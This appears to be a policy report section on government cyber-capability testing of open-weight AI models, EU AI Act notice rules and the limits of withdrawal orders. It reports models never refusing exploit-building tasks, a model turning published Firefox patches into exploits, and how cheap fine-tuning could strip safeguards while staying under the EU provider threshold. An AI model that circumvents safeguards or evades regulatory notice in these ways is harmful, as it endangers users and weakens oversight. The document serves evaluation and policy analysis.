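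CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers, so it needed no agreement with the developer. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI added that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards.

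The government had a chance to test Kimi K3 before its weights became public, because Moonshot launched the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, the models' task was to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

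| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0 |
| Most cyber-capable models tested | 28.5 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so the result applies best to small, poorly defended networks.

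These figures allow a partial marginal-risk assessment. Kimi K3 was clearly more capable than the open models already available, since it got six steps further than GLM-5.2. It was much weaker than the best closed models, but the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so it could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses to help. The tests did not compare it with ordinary hacking tools or measure how much it would help defenders, so they did not complete the NTIA's full test.

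Later evidence comes closer to real attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The experiment shows that an open model can attack widely used software cheaply, but it does not show how much more such a model offers than a closed model or a skilled person.

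AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot itself reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, a type of measure that the NTIA had thought might work. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The precaution therefore removed only a small part of the improvement, and users may be able to restore some of the lost capability by fine-tuning the model.

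CAISI's work falls short of the NTIA's programme in two ways. The evaluations described here are all of Chinese models, but the NTIA wanted to monitor risks wherever a model came from. More importantly, the government does not appear to have published any thresholds or said what it would do if a model crossed one.

One such threshold could be completing the simulated network attack in at least half of all attempts. By July 2026 two closed models had reached that threshold and Kimi K3 had not, so officials following the NTIA's plan would already have been choosing a response. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes making access to the American market conditional on safety tests for every model, open or closed. Another Just Security article recommends testing standards with risk thresholds, but notes that NIST can't make its guidelines binding.

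### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's test score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general capabilities index, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber version of it. UK AISI (2026) uses its own cyber tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete.

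| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general score | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, general score | 175 days at release |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general and cyber | About 6 months and 4 months |
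| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Average of leading open models since January | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's spring 2026 tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |

The gap between closed and open models depends partly on when it is measured. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had scored higher, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The 64-day figure matters more for policymaking because it is how long officials had before anyone could download a model with the same score.

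The estimated gap between open and closed models also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private software test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. A two-month gap on a general index may therefore understate the gap in a particular dangerous skill.

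Open models also seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older on the simulated network attack, a larger gap than on narrow cyber tasks. He suggests that open models can look strong but generalise less well. Closed models had completed the network attack in more than half of their attempts by July 2026, so if the seven-month gap held, an open model would do the same by about February 2027.

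The gap is not clearly shrinking. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. UK AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed from an earlier six to ten months, but Lee and Barry's later figure is near the top of UK AISI's new range.

Every gap in the table is shorter than the nine months between the Biden order and the NTIA's report. A government that began consulting the public only after a closed model crossed a threshold would probably finish too late. This supports the NTIA's advice to prepare responses in advance, the part of the programme that has produced the least so far.

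The warning period may be longer than these estimates suggest. The estimates start from a closed model's public release, but as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Officials can use the extra time only if the developer tells them what the private model can do, which developers in the United States now do voluntarily.

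## What notice achieves when the weights are published

A developer that keeps its weights private can switch a model off after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but no developer can switch off copies of published weights that people have already downloaded. Notice of an open release therefore helps only if someone acts on it before the weights are published, by testing the model, repairing the systems it could attack, or persuading the developer to change or postpone the release.

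### Open releases under the AI Act

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository for download. The developer is the provider, even if another company hosts the files.

The Act exempts open-source models from only some duties. A provider that qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint an authorised representative there. All qualifying providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

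To qualify, the provider must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. A licence that forbids commercial use, or charges companies with more than a certain number of users, does not qualify. The provider may verify users' identities for security and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to the public.

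The open-source exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so a provider whose open model passes 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as the provider of a closed one, including the Article 52 notice. A Chinese or American provider must also appoint a representative before release. The AI Office then has a contact inside the EU, but the representative has no more control over downloaded copies than the provider does.

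If a developer outside the EU excludes the European market "in a clear and unequivocal way" and another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. For an open-weight model, this could shift the duty to notify to a business that did not train the model and may not know how much compute went into it. The notice would also come after the weights were public, too late to serve as a warning.

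### When someone else changes the model

Anyone with the weights can train a model further, but the Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If a modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds that threshold, the modified model is also a systemic-risk model, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

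For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is:

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A modifier that does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Compute used for the modification | New provider if the original's compute is known? | New provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 FLOP | No | No |
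| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The company in the middle row has to send a notice only because the original developer kept its compute figure secret. Developers that publish the figure can therefore spare other companies from having to send a notice.

The top row, roughly the compute needed to fine-tune a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens, matters more for safety. A run of that size could weaken a model's safeguards, yet it uses about one three-millionth of the compute that would make the modifier a provider. The Commission calls its test indicative, so it could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. But someone who strips a model's safeguards and posts the result anonymously is unlikely to send a notice.

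The test also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, exceeds the threshold, but the second company added less than a third of the original compute. Under the indicative test the second company is not a provider, and the first never trained a model above the threshold, so neither has to notify. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

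### Three releases from late 2026

Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the roughly 3-trillion-parameter class and describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

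Moonshot does not appear to have published a compute figure. If the model uses about 100 billion of its parameters for each token, it would have passed the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than were used for Llama 3.1 405B. A model this large may well have passed the threshold, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

Even then, Moonshot might not have owed a notice for K3.1 Pro. It comes from the same pre-training run as Kimi K3, so a notice for Kimi K3 would also have covered it. Moonshot would have owed a new notice only if the extra post-training took the total over the threshold.

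If the total was still below the threshold, the Commission could designate the model for its capabilities, but the evidence of those capabilities is mixed. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On a private set of software tasks run by Amazon (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%.

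More is known about how Mistral trained Mistral Large 4. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company used 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months. Assuming a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 40% utilisation, the hardware-based method gives:

4,000 × (5.2 × 10^6) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

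That is about twice the EU threshold. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the total would be 1.0 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Le Fil IA's AI-written article *Mistral lance une préversion de son LLM frontière Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 3,800 chips, which would put the total just below the threshold at 20% utilisation.

The architecture-based method leaves some doubt about whether the model reached 10^25 FLOP. With 49 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 34 trillion training tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and Mistral does not appear to have published its token count. The duty to notify probably applied, but only Mistral has the records to confirm whether it did. As a French company, Mistral needs no representative.

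Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October and planned to release the weights after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. The weights were public by 29 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so it is unclear whether the AI Office was among them. Le Fil IA reports that selected partners received the preview weights and a version with lighter moderation.

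Mistral continued reinforcement learning during the three-week preview, raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. The testers' first results therefore did not fully describe the model that Mistral later published, and anyone who had tested its hacking ability at the start of the preview would have had to repeat the tests.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as both an online service and a download, without a preview period. TrustList's *Ergo launch* reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Training on about 30 trillion tokens would have taken it past the EU compute threshold, but Amazon does not appear to have disclosed how much compute or data it used.

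| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access begins | 23 October | 6 October | 1 December |
| Weights public | 4 November | By 29 October | 1 December |
| Time between | 12 days | About 23 days | None |
| Training compute | Unknown | Roughly 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, from the chip count | Unknown |
| EU duty to notify | Likely for Kimi K3, perhaps with no separate notice for this version | Probable | Unknown |
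| Publicly known notice | None | None | None |
| Reported US framework | Outside it | Outside it | Outside it |

The lack of publicly known notices is no evidence of a breach, because notices are confidential.

White House Order 14409 does not exclude open or foreign models, so the NSA director could designate any of the three as a covered frontier model. Whether he has assessed them is not public. The voluntary framework, however, reportedly leaves out open models.

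Those reported terms do not settle whether the framework applies to a model that is closed at first, during that initial period. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 were available to the public only as online services for their first weeks, and an American developer planning a similar release would need to know. Amazon could also have arranged early testing with CAISI, but it is not among the five companies known to have agreements with the centre.

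### Whether notice is useless without a power to delay

If officials cannot postpone the release of a dangerous open-weight model, they may only learn from the notice about harm they cannot prevent. This criticism applies to both US schemes. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it would normally have to gather evidence and answer the provider's objections first. That would have been difficult in the 12 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and Ergo had no such interval.

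Officials can do useful work without the power to delay a release, as they did with Kimi K3. In July, American and British testers published their findings four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. No legal notice prompted them. Moonshot had launched the online service first, so anyone could see that the weights were coming. A compulsory notice would be more useful for a release like Ergo's, which had no public preview for outsiders to test.

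A notice can also arrive much earlier than a preview. Suppose Mistral's two months of training ended just before 6 October. Training would have begun in early August, and a notice sent two weeks later would have reached the AI Office about ten weeks before the weights became public. Early tests of the unfinished model would not have been very useful, but officials could have recruited experts, reserved computers and agreed on access so that they were ready to start testing when the preview opened.

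The notice period helps defenders prepare for cyberattacks even if the release goes ahead as planned. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which measures how well a model finds, triggers and repairs real memory flaws in open-source programs. A maintainer given such a model three weeks early could fix some flaws before attackers had it. Mistral says it worked with security vendors during the preview to test how well the model reproduced and patched vulnerabilities.

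Users also have to install the patches, and the Firefox experiment showed that a model can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive it. Three weeks may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but very little time for a hospital with old equipment that engineers must update by hand.

The objection is much stronger for biological weapons. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, officials could warn laboratories and tighten checks on orders for genetic material, but they could not develop and distribute a vaccine in three weeks. If the developer refused to change its plans, officials would need the power to stop the release.

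Developers sometimes take precautions without being ordered to. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Mistral held its weights back for the preview. Early notice gives officials a chance to ask for such measures while they are still easy to take. For example, removing material from the training data is much easier before training than after it. But a company that has promised customers a release date, or fears losing them to a competitor, may refuse.

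Officials cannot delay a release they don't know about, so a power to delay would also depend on notice. It would gain time only until another developer published a similar model, which is the NTIA's point about marginal risk. Ergo came out 27 days after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored higher on three of four public coding tests in Amazon's own comparison. To the extent that coding tests indicate hacking ability, holding Ergo back another month would have denied attackers very little.

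Notice without a power to delay a release is worth having for cyber risks, because defenders can use even a few weeks to patch systems, but it is weak protection against dangers that nobody can patch.

### The developers left out of the US preview

Open-weight developers have had little say in the US framework for early testing. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of its conversations about the framework. A coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wants the framework published.

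The exclusion matters even if the framework exempts open models, because a developer that has not seen the text cannot confirm the exemption or tell whether it covers a model first offered as an online service. The developer also could not argue for a voluntary process that would let officials and trusted partners test an open model before its weights are published.

Such a route would be useful because early testing matters most when nobody can correct a mistake later. The government has reason to start with closed models, which usually reach new capabilities first, but that doesn't justify turning away an open-weight developer that wants its model tested.

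The complaint applies mainly to smaller companies. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, attended the White House's August briefing.

### What a withdrawal order can reach

If the Commission ordered a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, the provider could delete the official download, close its own online service, stop issuing updates and warn the companies that use the model. These steps would not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

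Copies of published weights spread quickly. On 3 December, two days after Ergo's release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison page, listed nine companies offering the model. Amazon was one of them, so an order to Amazon alone would have left the other eight services running unless their operators chose to stop or the authorities had separate powers over them.

Private copies are harder still to find. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Users may also have fine-tuned the model, merged it with another or renamed it, and few of them would count as providers under the one-third test. If the licence is genuinely open-source, anyone with a copy has the right to pass it on. Checking users' identities before the first download therefore does little to control where the copies go afterwards.

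Running a large model is harder than storing it. Even a compressed version of Mistral Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which most people would have to rent. Cloud companies could refuse to host a withdrawn model, which would stop some casual misuse. But a criminal group could still run the model on its own machines or through a cloud account that nobody checks.

Law-abiding users are the most likely to comply with the order. A European hospital that used the model to summarise records would probably stop, because it has lawyers and regulators to answer to, while a ransomware gang would keep its copy. The Commission would have to weigh the loss of legitimate uses against whatever misuse the order could still prevent.

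An order could do more about versions the provider has not yet published. Because K3.1 Pro counts as the same model as Kimi K3, an order restricting Kimi K3 could arguably have covered K3.1 Pro too. If the Commission had issued one before 4 November, Moonshot would have had to withhold the new weights from the European market while it still had the only copies.
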